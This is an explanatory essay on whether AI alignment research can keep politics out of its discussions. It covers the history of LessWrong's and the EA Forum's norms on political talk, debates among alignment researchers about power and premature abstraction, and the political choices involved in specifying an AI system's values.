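# Can AI alignment research avoid politics and still reason well about values?

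## Where the habit of avoiding politics comes from and what it covers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, or in line with human values. Part of that work is the technical problem of getting a system to pursue a chosen goal reliably. But first, someone has to decide which goals, principles or preferences the system should follow, and state them in a form that engineers can train it on. This step, called value specification, is the part of alignment where politics is hardest to keep out.

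Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong. The developer can train the chatbot to give an opinion, lay out the main positions, or decline. Each option involves a judgment about values, and the developer has to choose because the chatbot will produce some reply regardless. Giving an opinion means taking a side. Laying out the positions means deciding which to include and how to word them ("fetus" and "unborn child" suggest different views). Declining implies that a machine should stay silent on abortion, and plenty of users would disagree, particularly if the same chatbot readily tells them that slavery was wrong.

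The abortion question is political in two ways. It is a partisan dispute, at least in the United States, where a person's position signals which political camp they belong to. It also raises an authority question, which is whose values count, or who decides, when people disagree. The company, its users, a government, or the majority in the user's country could decide how the chatbot answers. Partisan disputes and authority questions often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answers for training may disagree about how blunt it should be with a user who has written a bad novel. That disagreement isn't partisan, but someone must still decide whose ratings to follow.

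Many alignment researchers belong to communities with an avoidance norm, a written or unwritten rule that discourages political discussion. People who defend such a rule usually have partisan disputes in mind. Whether the community also stops discussing authority questions depends on how broadly members interpret the rule. The best-known avoidance norm in alignment began as advice that readers interpreted much more broadly than its author worded it.

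### The 2007 essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the first people to write at length about alignment, published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human thinking. The essay opens with an evolutionary explanation of how people argue about politics. Yudkowsky writes that our ancestors' sex, wealth, allies and reputation depended on politics, and that being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. On this account, people who argue about the minimum wage today use instincts that evolved for far more dangerous disputes. Yudkowsky calls the reasons obvious and offers no evidence for them, but the essay's practical advice would hold even if people learned the same habits from school or television.

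The essay's most famous phrase is "arguments are soldiers". Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, and conceding a point feels like treachery. This describes motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants instead of the most accurate one. Yudkowsky adds that people who weigh evidence fairly in their work as scientists can stop doing so as soon as an issue has a "Blue or Green position", his stand-ins for real parties. If that is right, technical skill won't protect an alignment researcher from motivated reasoning. Psychologists have since tested this claim in experiments.

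Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI itself. Nonmonotonic reasoning is the branch of logic that deals with conclusions a reasoner may have to withdraw on learning something new. A standard problem in it is roughly this: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? The problem is about what a program should do when two general rules conflict, and it could be posed without Nixon. Yudkowsky asks what the example could achieve apart from distracting students and making Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses, and suspects that its author couldn't resist a dig at the other side. That motive is a guess, but the example is a needless distraction whatever the motive was.

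Yudkowsky's advice is narrow. Writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics if they can. Writers whose point is about politics should use an old case, such as Louis XVI in the French Revolution. If the topic is a current one, such as attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, they can discuss it but should not blame the whole Republican Party. Yudkowsky says outright that he is not asking the community to be apolitical, and he calls politics an important domain for individuals to apply their reason to. But one sentence supports avoiding politics more broadly, because it calls politics a terrible domain in which to discuss rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational", and no group of people has ever met that condition.

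### How advice about examples became a taboo

In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason better, and the essay moved there along with its readers, who have kept citing it. LessWrong's list of later posts that link to the essay runs from 2007 to May 2026, and one of the newest is about motivated reasoning in theories of AI risk.

By January 2012 the forum had what one member, thomblake, called a "no-politics" norm. In *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012), thomblake argued that members were applying the essay well beyond its original intent, and proposed relaxing the norm and sending passing activists to a separate thread. One member replied that the taboo was among the best things about the site. Another predicted that a politics thread would lead people to label each other Blue or Green and carry those labels into every other discussion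 and vote. A third complained that a vocal part of the forum treated as off limits not only the latest maneuvers of Newt Gingrich and Mitt Romney but also democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries. Democracy versus authoritarianism is clearly a question about authority, so if the complaint was accurate, the taboo had come to cover both senses of "political" within five years of the essay.

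A supporter of the norm answered in 2012 that it was never absolute, and that members could discuss politics if they really needed to. The supporter's examples included a bill before Congress to regulate research on safe AI, and Vladimir Putin making cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of later revival) mandatory for everyone in Russia, which suggests that the two seemed about equally unlikely at the time.

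A later LessWrong post, *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), suggests that the advice grew into this because people remembered the essay's catchy title rather than the several pieces of advice under it. They told their friends that politics is the mind-killer, some of the friends heard that politics is bad, and the site ended up with a vague norm against it. The post then reprints the essay under a duller name, in the hope that this one will stick. A commenter adds that it is more polite to tell a newcomer that politics kills minds in general than to say that this newcomer in particular reasons too badly to discuss it.

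Rob Bensinger's *Politics is hard mode* (2014) quotes Miri Mogilevsky, who reported that people outside LessWrong mostly met the phrase "politics is the mind-killer" in comment threads, as a sneer at anyone who cared about politics. Mogilevsky liked the idea more after reading Yudkowsky's essay, but had two objections. First, nobody is fully rational, so taking the phrase literally would leave everyone to think about politics alone, without help from the people best placed to give it. Second, "politics" covers so much that many would count a woman's description of attending mostly male gatherings as political. Yudkowsky replied that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to what he meant.

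Bensinger did not think this settled the matter, because people's snap judgments about what counts as political may themselves follow party lines. People also often see the status quo as neutral and objections to it as political. Developers can make the same mistake when they specify a chatbot's values. The defaults they choose will tend to look apolitical to anyone who shares them, so a rule against politics would silence people who object to the defaults and leave the defaults in place.

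Bensinger wanted a slogan that described politics as difficult instead of contaminating, and was not asking for more political talk. One commenter replied sharply that a player who fails at a video game on hard mode knows it and can switch to an easier setting, while a person who reasons badly about politics can go a whole lifetime thinking that everyone else is wrong. The same commenter gave 2014 page views from Slate Star Codex, a blog closely associated with LessWrong. The median post on race and gender had about 8,000 views. Posts tagged "things i will regret writing", mostly angry political ones, had about 16,000, roughly five times the figure for posts on rationality. These numbers are decent evidence that politics crowds out other subjects, but they don't show that people reason worse about politics, which was the essay's concern.

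### The rules as they stand

LessWrong today mostly limits the visibility of political posts rather than banning them. Members may write about almost anything on their personal blogs within the site. The front page, which newcomers see, takes posts that are broadly relevant, likely to stay relevant for years, and written to explain rather than persuade. Most political posts fail at least one of those tests, so they stay on personal blogs, where readers can see them by changing a setting or looking for them.

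The rule has changed several times. In *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* (2020), the moderators warned that they might hide posts about that year's US presidential election from the home page, the recent discussion feed, and even the page that lists all posts. They acknowledged that the norm had become "a bit more expansive" than the essay. Commenters disagreed about what the earlier rule had been. One member of the site's team thought there had basically been a ban at the previous election, before personal blogs existed. A longtime user recalled no hard ban, only an implicit norm that people chose to follow.

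The moderators made an exception during the pandemic. In the winter of 2020–21, they put Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly Covid updates on the front page, although some of these posts called for the end of the World Health Organization and insulted the mayor of New York. They acknowledged that the posts did not meet their guidelines, but judged that many readers had no other good source of information in a crisis. Commenters on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* pointed out that the rule therefore applied to everyone except favored writers, and one moderator there shared their discomfort.

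The fullest statement of the current norms is *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (Raemon, August 2021). It asks members to read thirteen posts before they discuss politics on the site, beginning with Yudkowsky's essay and including Bensinger's reply to it, and to be extra careful and charitable. It says that posts driven by the news will get little visibility, and that new users who came to weigh in on a current controversy should try other topics first. The page had the same wording in September 2026.

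The head of LessWrong gave a slightly different account in a comment from the mid-2020s. He wrote that the site had discouraged US politics for many years but had stopped four or five years earlier, as politics became more relevant to members' goals. Political posts still had to try hard to be timeless and non-partisan to appear on the front page. He also rejected a reader's suggestion that administrators write so that nobody could guess which party they prefer, because he thought that people's political opinions matter and that systematically hiding them would be bad conduct.

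This is hard to fully reconcile with a page that still steers newcomers toward other subjects. The written rule has loosened faster than the habit of avoiding politics, and some members clearly believe the old norm is still in force. In January 2026, a post titled *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"* noted that readers were asking why the site suddenly had a run of partisan posts. One reply complained that admitting to a breach of the norm does not excuse it.

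The other relevant forum is the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied alignment research with much of its money and staff. The forum adopted its policy on politics during a US presidential campaign, and its user guide still summarized the policy in a version that lists the moderators as of August 2025. The policy allows political posts but keeps three kinds off the default front page: those for or against a candidate, those that neutrally ask for opinions about a candidate, and those on policies with only a tenuous link to the movement's main causes. Posts on policies directly linked to those causes, which include AI safety, can go on the front page. A post on how governments should regulate AI therefore qualifies, unless it discusses which candidate would do it better.

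A user's post tested that line before the 2024 election. It compared the two presidential candidates on five issues, AI governance first among them, and recommended one. The post was gaining votes when the moderators moved it to the less visible category, a little over an hour after it went up. Critics pointed out that bitter quarrels about organizations within the movement had stayed on the front page, and asked why elections had to meet a higher standard. Defenders answered that the movement would have to work with whoever won. A year later, *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) argued that low visibility reinforces itself. If people rarely discuss politics in public, they think about it less, and newcomers conclude that nobody cares. This is one member's observation with no measurement behind it, but the process it describes would work without a ban.

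### Why forum rules matter to alignment

This matters to alignment because the field grew up largely on these sites. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives in founding the forum was to help people reason better about AI, at a time when most people found the idea of dangerous AI weird. LessWrong's team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work, and the software automatically copies everything posted there to LessWrong. Researchers published much of the early work on alignment on these sites and argued about it in the comments, under the same moderators and in front of the same readers. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, has suggested that the community developed a blind spot about power.

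However, most of the people who decide how a chatbot behaves now work at companies, and many other alignment researchers work at universities. The forums' rules don't apply in either place. A company that sells to customers of every party has commercial reasons for caution that are unrelated to the 2007 blog post. A university researcher may have colleagues in political theory who study and debate authority. The forum norm is one influence on the field, strongest among people who learned alignment online, and evidence about it does not necessarily apply to everyone else.

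### Five possible norms

People on these forums have tried or proposed at least five ways to handle political discussion besides avoiding it entirely or allowing it without limits.

1. A full ban. Nobody discusses political topics at all. The LessWrong taboo of 2012 came close to this, at least as its critics described it. Authority questions go out along with partisan disputes unless someone deliberately makes room for them.

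2. A ban on partisan digs only. This is what Yudkowsky actually recommended. Any subject is open, and writers leave out needless political examples and swipes at a whole party.

3. General terms only. Members discuss how politics works without naming live cases. A defender of the 2020 election notice gave an illustration: to explain how factions form, invent one that thinks vanilla causes cancer and another that thinks it doesn't, and readers won't start fighting over which real faction is right. Another user replied that if the best examples of an abstraction are political, readers will either think of them anyway or lose interest. There is also the risk that Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, calls premature abstraction: moving a dispute to general terms before the concrete case has shown which general terms fit.

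4. Separate venues. Political discussion goes on, but somewhere that casual visitors won't stumble into it. Both forums now do roughly this. Some members in 2012 wanted to go further, with separate pseudonyms for political threads and no voting in them, so that grudges would stay put.

5. Structured debate. People discuss the contested question itself, under set rules such as balanced briefing material, trained moderators and groups that mix opposing views. LessWrong has little experience of this. The nearest thing is an event like *Political Prereqs* (2024), which asked participants to read three essays and come prepared to discuss them. The essays were about how to discuss politics.

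## Arguments for and against keeping politics out of alignment work

People give at least five separate reasons for keeping politics out of alignment discussions. Some worry about how politics affects the people already in a discussion, some about who would join it, and others about how outsiders would react. These worries depend on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

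### The case for avoidance

The most familiar reason for keeping politics out of alignment work is that politics makes people reason worse, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay. This justifies a norm of avoiding politics only if people who reason well about technical questions reason noticeably worse once party loyalties come in, and if good rules of discussion would not repair most of the damage. Defenders of the norm rarely argue for the second condition, but if it is false, better rules would be a more sensible response than silence. The argument is also weaker for questions about authority that carry no party label.

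The LessWrong post *Political topics attract participants* (2015) makes a different argument. Even if every current member could discuss politics calmly, political threads would still attract strangers used to the norms of ordinary political debate, and there are far more of them than a forum can teach. The post argues that a forum probably can't choose to have slightly more politics, only as little as it can manage or politics in every thread. It also suggests that even a half-hearted norm against politics would work, since people would break it now and then without drawing a crowd.

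Commenters asked for evidence beyond intuition, and one had noticed no influx of people who wanted to argue about politics. The author agreed that LessWrong was not being hurt at the time. The closest thing to an example was Slate Star Codex, where one reader thought the comments were getting worse. So the argument holds only if political newcomers argue worse than existing members and arrive faster than the community can absorb them. That is plausible for a website that anyone can join, but it hardly applies to a company's alignment team or a university department, which choose their own members.

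A third worry is that political talk would associate AI safety with one political side. When Wei Dai proposed relaxing LessWrong's norm against discussing politics in 2019, one commenter wanted a place to discuss AI risk without readers connecting them to political opinions posted on the same site. Another had already stopped mentioning LessWrong to people offline because it contained too much that an unfriendly reader could pick out and quote. Dai conceded that this was probably a dealbreaker for many people, perhaps including himself. But he thought that AI risk was political anyway, and that the movement would come into conflict with other people's politics as it grew, whether or not its members had learned about politics by then.

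The association argument works only if outsiders judge research by its political associations and researchers can prevent this by staying silent about politics. The first condition is easy to believe, but the second is doubtful, because even when researchers never mention politics, outsiders can guess their political camp from their employers, donors and home cities.

Another commenter in Dai's thread worried that if the forum hosted arguments about live political issues, powerful people with an interest in controlling the conversation might try to do so. The commenter thought LessWrong's poor reputation had protected it. Google's second suggestion for the site's name was that it was a cult, which made it useless to anyone with a political agenda. The commenter therefore argued that a forum for politics should have its own domain and untraceable usernames, so that the community could abandon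 it if things went badly.

This argument holds only if powerful people ignore the field unless it discusses politics. That may have been true in 2019. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, reports in *What just happened?* (2026) that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. With that much money involved, people will want to influence alignment researchers whether or not they discuss politics.

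LessWrong's own history bears on these worries. *Politics is the mind-killer, but maybe we should talk about it anyway* recalls that the community mostly stayed out of political fights during the years when, in its author's view, social-justice politics dominated debate among educated people. The author reports that some people would credit this for the community coming through "mostly unscathed", since it avoided internal splits and did not make itself a target. Others might call it "blind luck" and argue that the community would have been next in line if one side had won overwhelmingly. The author suspects that members were too inexperienced to have changed much either way. We can't tell which explanation is right from one community's experience in one period.

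### "Friendly to who?"

The fifth reason is unusual because it directly concerns the authority question. Yudkowsky's early term for an aligned system was "Friendly AI", and skeptics liked to ask "Friendly to who?" In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), Andrew Critch quotes Yudkowsky's recollection of a vague sense of common purpose among people who thought about alignment. Yudkowsky calls it "a fragile equilibrium" that he had to defend whenever "some wise fool" asked the question.

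According to Critch, influential people in the community deliberately avoided the subject, and Critch sometimes did too. They feared that businesses and governments would start to worry about whose values a powerful AI would serve, and would then argue or actually fight over it. The same fear shaped coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for setting an AI's goals, which aimed to give people no motive to fight over its starting point. Avoiding the subject might have kept it quiet for a while, because the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, then accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI.

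The plan needed a small group's silence to delay or soften a contest for control. Yudkowsky blames Elon Musk's entry into AI for ending the common purpose, but admits that it may never have had a chance of lasting. Critch thinks the question is now moot, because silence on a forum will not merge OpenAI with DeepMind or make the US and Chinese governments forget that AI is important. One commenter was harsher, writing that the importance of competition had been "blindingly obvious in 1995".

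Avoiding political discussion would have caused a problem even if it had worked. The system's builders would still have had to decide whose values it followed, and the only people thinking about that decision would have been people who had already agreed not to discuss it.

### The blind spot about power

Critch was mainly concerned with how avoiding politics had affected the community's own thinking. Critch works on situations in which many AI systems serve many people or organizations with conflicting aims, and found it much harder to interest LessWrong readers in this subject than to interest conscientious AI researchers elsewhere. More than one reader told Critch privately that the subject must be unimportant, or that the outsiders who cared about it must reason badly. Critch suspected instead that the LessWrong readers were biased.

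Critch based part of the explanation on personal experience. As a graduate student around 2010 to 2013, Critch would tell people that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They would ask who gets to decide how safe AI should be, and then the conversation would no longer be about the threat. Critch learned to resist such questions, but by 2015 had come to think they mattered even for technical work, and then found that everyone else resisted them too.

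The field's starting point may have made this worse. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a research agenda about aligning one AI with one person or group. This was a reasonable place to start because it is the simplest version of the problem. But skeptics were then dismissing AI risk altogether, and Critch speculates that MIRI's friends defended the simple version so often that they stopped considering more complex ones.

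Critch also blames the aversion to politics. By Critch's count, 32 LessWrong posts with scores of at least 32 cited Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. Readers who doubt their own ability to stay sane about politics may avoid it. They then get no practice, stay bad at it, and help build a community that attracts others who dislike the subject. Critch adds that at least five people in the community, all respected as thinkers, had admitted that they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them. A defender of avoidance could also cite those five people as evidence, since their difficulty is roughly what one would expect from the 2007 essay.

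Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, replied that Critch had conflated the study of how AIs and the people they represent might bargain, compete or cooperate with the practice of choosing actions by how they shift the balance of power. Christiano thought the community did far more work on bargaining than most AI researchers did. He estimated that bargaining took up 10–20% of the community's work but less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. His figures are rough guesses, but the gap is wide enough that a careful count would probably not reverse it. He agreed that the community spent less time on shifting power, and said that he had explicitly chosen to look for outcomes that benefit everyone instead.

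Critch answered that the average AI researcher was the wrong comparison. The people who will shape the future are those who are best at shifting power, and the community mostly looked down on their skills. Critch then gave a causal chain for how the weakness might have developed:

1. Many people in the community are very afraid of being manipulated.
2. When they see someone choose actions in order to shift power, they feel manipulated, and react with fear, disgust or anger.
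3. They come to avoid more than the actions. They also stop thinking about which actions would be best, and about how power works in general.
4. This adds to the other causes, such as the habit of studying one AI with one master, and the community ends up thinking too little about power.

However, Critch points out that the same fear also drives people to learn careful reasoning, which makes them better at thinking about power. Fear helps some people and hurts others, depending on whether they respond by studying the subject or by avoiding it. Critch wanted the community to keep its commitment to rationality and make space to write about power. Critch was more confident that the weakness existed than that this chain of causes explained it.

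Christiano found the chain plausible for contests over power but "kind of a stretch" for the study of conflict. He said that trying to shift the balance of power mostly is politics, while studying conflict involves thinking about politics. People who dislike doing something may also dislike discussing it, but he thought Critch had not shown this. The distinction mattered to him because, in his experience, arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussion of conflict did. He also saw strong social pressure outside the community to turn every discussion of alignment into one about who should have power.

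Christiano makes the stronger argument about how much the community studies conflict, but that argument doesn't fully cover value specification. Deciding whose ratings will train a chatbot gives some people influence over others even if nobody involved wants a fight, and it is not a problem in game theory. Christiano says that the community traditionally avoids questions about how to shift power, and that its members resist when someone insists that "who" is the important question and seems "eager to get started on the fighting". That resistance will sometimes lead them to dismiss people who only wanted an answer.

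Critch's argument holds only if alignment researchers are worse at thinking about power than the people they will have to deal with, and if avoiding politics is one cause of this. Nobody in the exchange measured either. Commenters offered other explanations for the neglect of problems with several parties. One thought it was enough that these problems are harder than problems with one party, so fewer people in any field study them. Another, who worked on controlling the goals of a single AI, thought competition between AIs was just as important but had "nothing intelligent to say" about it, which is a reasonable basis for working on something else.

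A third commenter suggested that the community prefers to see disagreements as mistakes that reasoning can fix, rather than as conflicts between people who want different things. People attached to that view would be slow to accept that power matters, because that would mean discussion cannot settle some disputes. Someone replied that the community's most famous thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI turns everything into paperclips, is about an enormous imbalance of power. That is a fair point, though the thought experiment involves conflict with a single AI rather than among colleagues.

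Critch later argued in *Safety isn't safety* (2024) that no technical field, including alignment, is so reliably helpful that its researchers can stop worrying about how other people will apply their work. This claim does not depend on any of the psychology above, so it could be true even if alignment researchers were excellent at thinking about power.

### Premature abstraction

In 2019, Wei Dai argued that the norm of discussing politics only in general terms makes the reasoning worse. The norm looks like a good compromise because it keeps political insights in the discussion while avoiding political disputes.

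His argument starts from the difficulty of finding the right general terms for a dispute. If the norm makes people move to general terms immediately, whoever raised the issue has to find those terms alone, and nobody else can compare them with the case that prompted them. A poor choice of terms then goes unnoticed and affects every later argument.

People also tend to raise political issues because they already have a strong intuition about them. Once they find general terms that seem to fit, they build an argument in those terms that supports their side. Readers who see only the general principle are less likely to notice this than readers who can see the original case, and they are being asked to accept a conclusion about a case they don't know exists. If the general terms are wrong, the stated argument may have almost nothing to do with the intuition behind it. Critics can then refute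 the argument without changing the author's mind, which frustrates both sides. Dai points out that this can happen even when the author's intuition was correct.

Dai's example was a 2009 dispute on LessWrong. Some members found certain comments offensive, while others denied that they were or could not see why anyone would think so. Three other longtime members had tried to work out how to think about the problem before Dai did. Each could read the comments and the earlier attempts and judge what was missing. Dai asked how the community could have reached a better account if only a few people had been able to see the comments.

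A critic asked whether that debate had done AI safety any good, and guessed that it had done harm by linking the subject to political drama. Dai accepted that it had been bad in the short term, at least as a distraction, but thought it was probably good in the long run because members came away understanding how people give and take offense, and could handle later quarrels better. Both relied on memory and judgment. Open discussion did let several people work on the same problem, but the person who judged the final account an improvement had helped write it.

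Another commenter had seen something similar in disputes among organizations in the community. Alice and Bob disagree. Alice decides that Bob doesn't understand some principle, and writes a long post explaining it. The post is usually useful, and the principle usually turns out not to be what they disagreed about. (The commenter then noticed that the comment was itself a general principle with the names left out.)

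This could happen in value specification. Suppose a researcher who is thinking of climate change proposes that a chatbot should defer to expert consensus, and a colleague agrees. Months later they find that the rule also commits the chatbot to a position on rent control, which most economists oppose and many tenants support. Discussing both issues at the start would have made the meeting more heated, but it would have tested the rule. Dai's argument holds only if cases like this are common and people are better at spotting a bad principle when they can see the politics behind it. The second condition is uncertain, because seeing a live political case may also make people defend whatever principle suits their side.

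### Where political discussion should happen

The main counterproposal in Dai's thread was to discuss politics only in person. The commenter who proposed it thought that people arguing online drift into trying to win, and that strict academic norms can prevent this for technical subjects but not for politics. Dai asked how much progress in AI safety would slow down if people could discuss it only face to face. The commenter replied that it would slow a good deal, but that political discussion would not suffer from the same restriction and might improve. Dai doubted that private conversations could produce enough ideas, or spread them widely enough, to solve the political problems around AI.

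This proposal depends on people reasoning better about politics face to face than in writing. They may well be more polite in person. But the commenter admitted that the proposal would be harder to follow for anyone who doesn't live near other members, as people in the San Francisco Bay Area do. A group of friends in one city is also likely to have similar politics, so the people best placed to notice a shared assumption would be absent.

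Others thought that members should learn about politics somewhere else. Dai had tried this, and had found plenty of places to do politics or watch it, but few where people shared enough background, such as game theory, to analyze it with him. In the 2015 thread on entry, one reader had compared avoiding hard topics to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better. Someone had replied that the world needs to debate those topics, but that this doesn't mean LessWrong should. This reply is strongest for subjects like tax rates, where the forum has no special knowledge, and much weaker for the question of which values an AI should have, because alignment researchers will help to answer that question whether or not they discuss it.

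The most basic objection to any such boundary was that the topics that count as political vary by time and place. A commenter in Dai's thread noted that astronomy was not political in Berkeley in 2019 but was in Rome in 1632, the year Galileo published the book for which the Inquisition tried him. People there whose methods worked only on topics their society found uncontroversial would have gotten the solar system wrong. The commenter doubted that such methods would be good enough to solve alignment in Berkeley in 2039.

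Someone replied that human reasoning is very sensitive to circumstances, and that a simple rule of thumb would exclude roughly the same topics as a careful theory of what makes discussion go bad, but take much less time to develop. This is a good defense of a rough rule for a forum this year, but it doesn't address the worry about alignment, because a rule that excludes whatever is controversial will eventually exclude alignment itself. However, the Rome example works only if avoiding a dangerous topic kept people from learning the skills they needed to discuss it. An astronomer in Rome could have reasoned perfectly well in private and kept quiet because of the Inquisition.

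A reader of *Politics is the mind-killer, but maybe we should talk about it anyway* made the more modest proposal to discuss policies and leave out parties. The reader said that most people agree billionaires should not have undue influence over elections, but that half of them will suddenly feel more or less strongly about it if the billionaire is George Soros or one of the Kochs. If that is right, removing the names removes much of the bias. But it also removes the case that shows whether people apply the principle evenly, which Dai wanted to keep. The thread itself supports the proposal, because it went badly after the post used the word "woke". Many of the replies were about what the word meant and which side the author was on.

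### Ngo's call for political thinking

In March 2025 the alignment researcher Ngo did roughly what critics of avoidance had asked for when he published *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the transcript of a talk to effective altruists. He argued that AI safety had begun to affect the world on a large scale and could now do harm on that scale too, so people in the field needed to understand the social and political forces around them. He gave environmentalism as a warning, because he thought it had done great damage by opposing things like nuclear power.

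Ngo also described a split within AI safety. Some people want central control because they mainly fear that AI will let small groups do enormous harm, while others want to spread power out because they mainly fear that AI will concentrate it. He associated the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and worried that the two would end up at war. He wanted rules for AI, modeled on the US Constitution, with checks and balances that both groups could trust. This is a serious attempt to answer a question about authority, and it would be hard to make without mentioning parties.

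Much of the response disputed Ngo's facts. He had said that environmentalism "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power, and a commenter pointed out that oil, gas and coal companies were already doing that. He had also blamed regulation for slower growth in the EU, using a chart in which the US economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by about 35%. Another commenter noted that the US population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%, which means both economies grew by about 29% per person (1.55/1.20 and 1.35/1.05). Other readers then found sources that do show a gap in productivity, so regulation may still matter, but the chart was poor evidence for it. When someone questioned a chart of government spending, Ngo replied that another person had doubted it before and that he had never gotten around to checking.

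The sharpest exchange was about Elon Musk, whom Ngo had described as wanting to decentralize control over information. One commenter accused Ngo of believing an obvious lie. Ngo conceded that he should have separated a group's stated platform from his view of what it really wanted. Another commenter turned the accusation of bad faith into a checkable prediction by offering an even bet that, within a year, Musk would clearly endorse censorship of his own critics or the Trump administration's.

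Ngo had asked his audience to take his more provocative claims at about 80% of their stated strength, because "I'm very good at projecting confidence". He later agreed that much of his political thinking was sloppy and said he regretted giving the talk. He said he was choosing speed over precision, as early writers on AI risk had done when mainstream researchers dismissed them for having no equations. The comparison is limited, because nobody could test claims about superintelligence in 2008, while the population of the United States was easy to look up in 2025.

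A defender of avoidance can say that Ngo, a capable alignment researcher, made elementary mistakes when he turned to politics, as one would expect from the 2007 essay. A critic can say that he made them because he lacked practice, and that readers caught several of them because the talk was public. Both readings fit, and choosing between them would require knowing whether Ngo makes fewer mistakes on technical subjects and whether he and his readers improve with practice.

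A later dispute fits Dai's argument better. Ngo wrote on LessWrong that people in AI safety would admit a taboo belief might be true but would not follow its implications, and that he could not make progress on politics there. Some replies said his earlier post was too vague to engage with. It hinted at sensitive claims without stating or supporting them. One reader sympathized with his caution but pointed out that nobody could tell whether he was right. Others said he had bundled many separate claims together, so a reader who rejected one would vote against the whole post. This is close to what Dai predicted, in that Ngo still made his argument but the taboo led him to leave out the part readers needed to check.

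### Politics inside the field

By 2026 Ngo had turned to a kind of politics that doesn't involve parties. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers helped AI companies advance capabilities while telling themselves that they were making AI safer. He says they were extremely afraid to criticize powerful people in public, and were so committed to assuming good faith that nobody could establish who was lying or engaged in motivated reasoning. As an example, he describes rereading an old post that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies and finding that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that rationalists and effective altruists are averse to thinking about how incentives and power skew their own reasoning, and describes a case in which he failed to account for this himself.

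This extends Critch's argument to the researchers' own employers and funders, where a ban on party politics would offer no protection. The extended argument holds only if public criticism was missing and could have changed what the companies did. Ngo's own vote is good evidence that fear discouraged some criticism, but it is harder to show that more criticism would have changed the companies' behavior. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, agrees that the community has sacrificed clear thinking about politics for conformity. But it argues that demands for accountability might have shown only that the community could not enforce them. It reviews a series of internal battles at OpenAI, including the failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and finds that people concerned about safety lost most of them.

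Another reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward* (2026), blames political naivety for the field's failures but doubts that better norms would fix them. It proposes splitting AI safety into an intellectual arm, a political arm and an arm concerned with capital. The intellectual arm could keep its careful norms while the others dealt with governments and investors. The reply would give the intellectual arm authority over the other two to stop money and politics from taking over, but it does not explain why the people with the money would agree.

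## Whether values can be specified without a political choice

Several proposals for specifying an AI system's values leave someone to decide whose values count, although some leave a much smaller choice than others. These proposals come close to promising a method that takes in data about people and produces the right values with no further judgment from anyone. Such a method would make the case for keeping politics out of alignment much stronger, because researchers could avoid politics without leaving a question about authority undiscussed.

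### The technical problem and the normative problem

Researchers often separate the normative problem of specifying values from the technical problem of making a system act on them. This division seems to give engineers a legitimate way to avoid politics, because they can work on the technical problem and leave the normative one to philosophers, voters or lawyers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses "simple thesis" to mean the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts this because the way engineers build a system may limit the values they can give it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This goal closely resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much happiness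 as they can. It fits less well with rights, which forbid some acts however much good would come of them. An engineer who picks a training method may therefore favor one moral theory before anyone has discussed morality.

That example was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Developers have since trained language models to criticize and revise their own answers using a list of principles. Such a list can include rights as easily as happiness, but someone still has to write it.

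Other methods have the system infer values from what people do, so no one has to write them down. Gabriel points out that the engineers must then choose whose behavior to use, and whether to leave out people they consider cruel or fanatical. People also do many things they believe are wrong, so even a perfect record of human behavior would not show how an AI should behave.

Gabriel's main argument would apply even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people would still disagree about how to live, and that evidence and argument alone would not persuade them all. Building the theory into a powerful AI would then impose it on people who reject it. So he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles for people who disagree, which is a problem in political theory.

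Someone who is sure of the moral truth could answer that imposing it is sometimes right. Most people today, for example, would impose the abolition of slavery on a slaveholder. Gabriel's argument does depend on the value that people are free and equal, which some people reject. But his critic also takes a position on who should have authority, by giving it to whoever knows the truth.

Gabriel considers human rights as common ground, because people from many traditions endorse them for different reasons. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, only rule out some actions and don't specify what an AI should do otherwise. Rights to goods like health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed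 on what the principles meant and how to apply them. This is close to what Wei Dai feared from premature abstraction, because people can agree on the word "fairness" for years if they never discuss a specific case.

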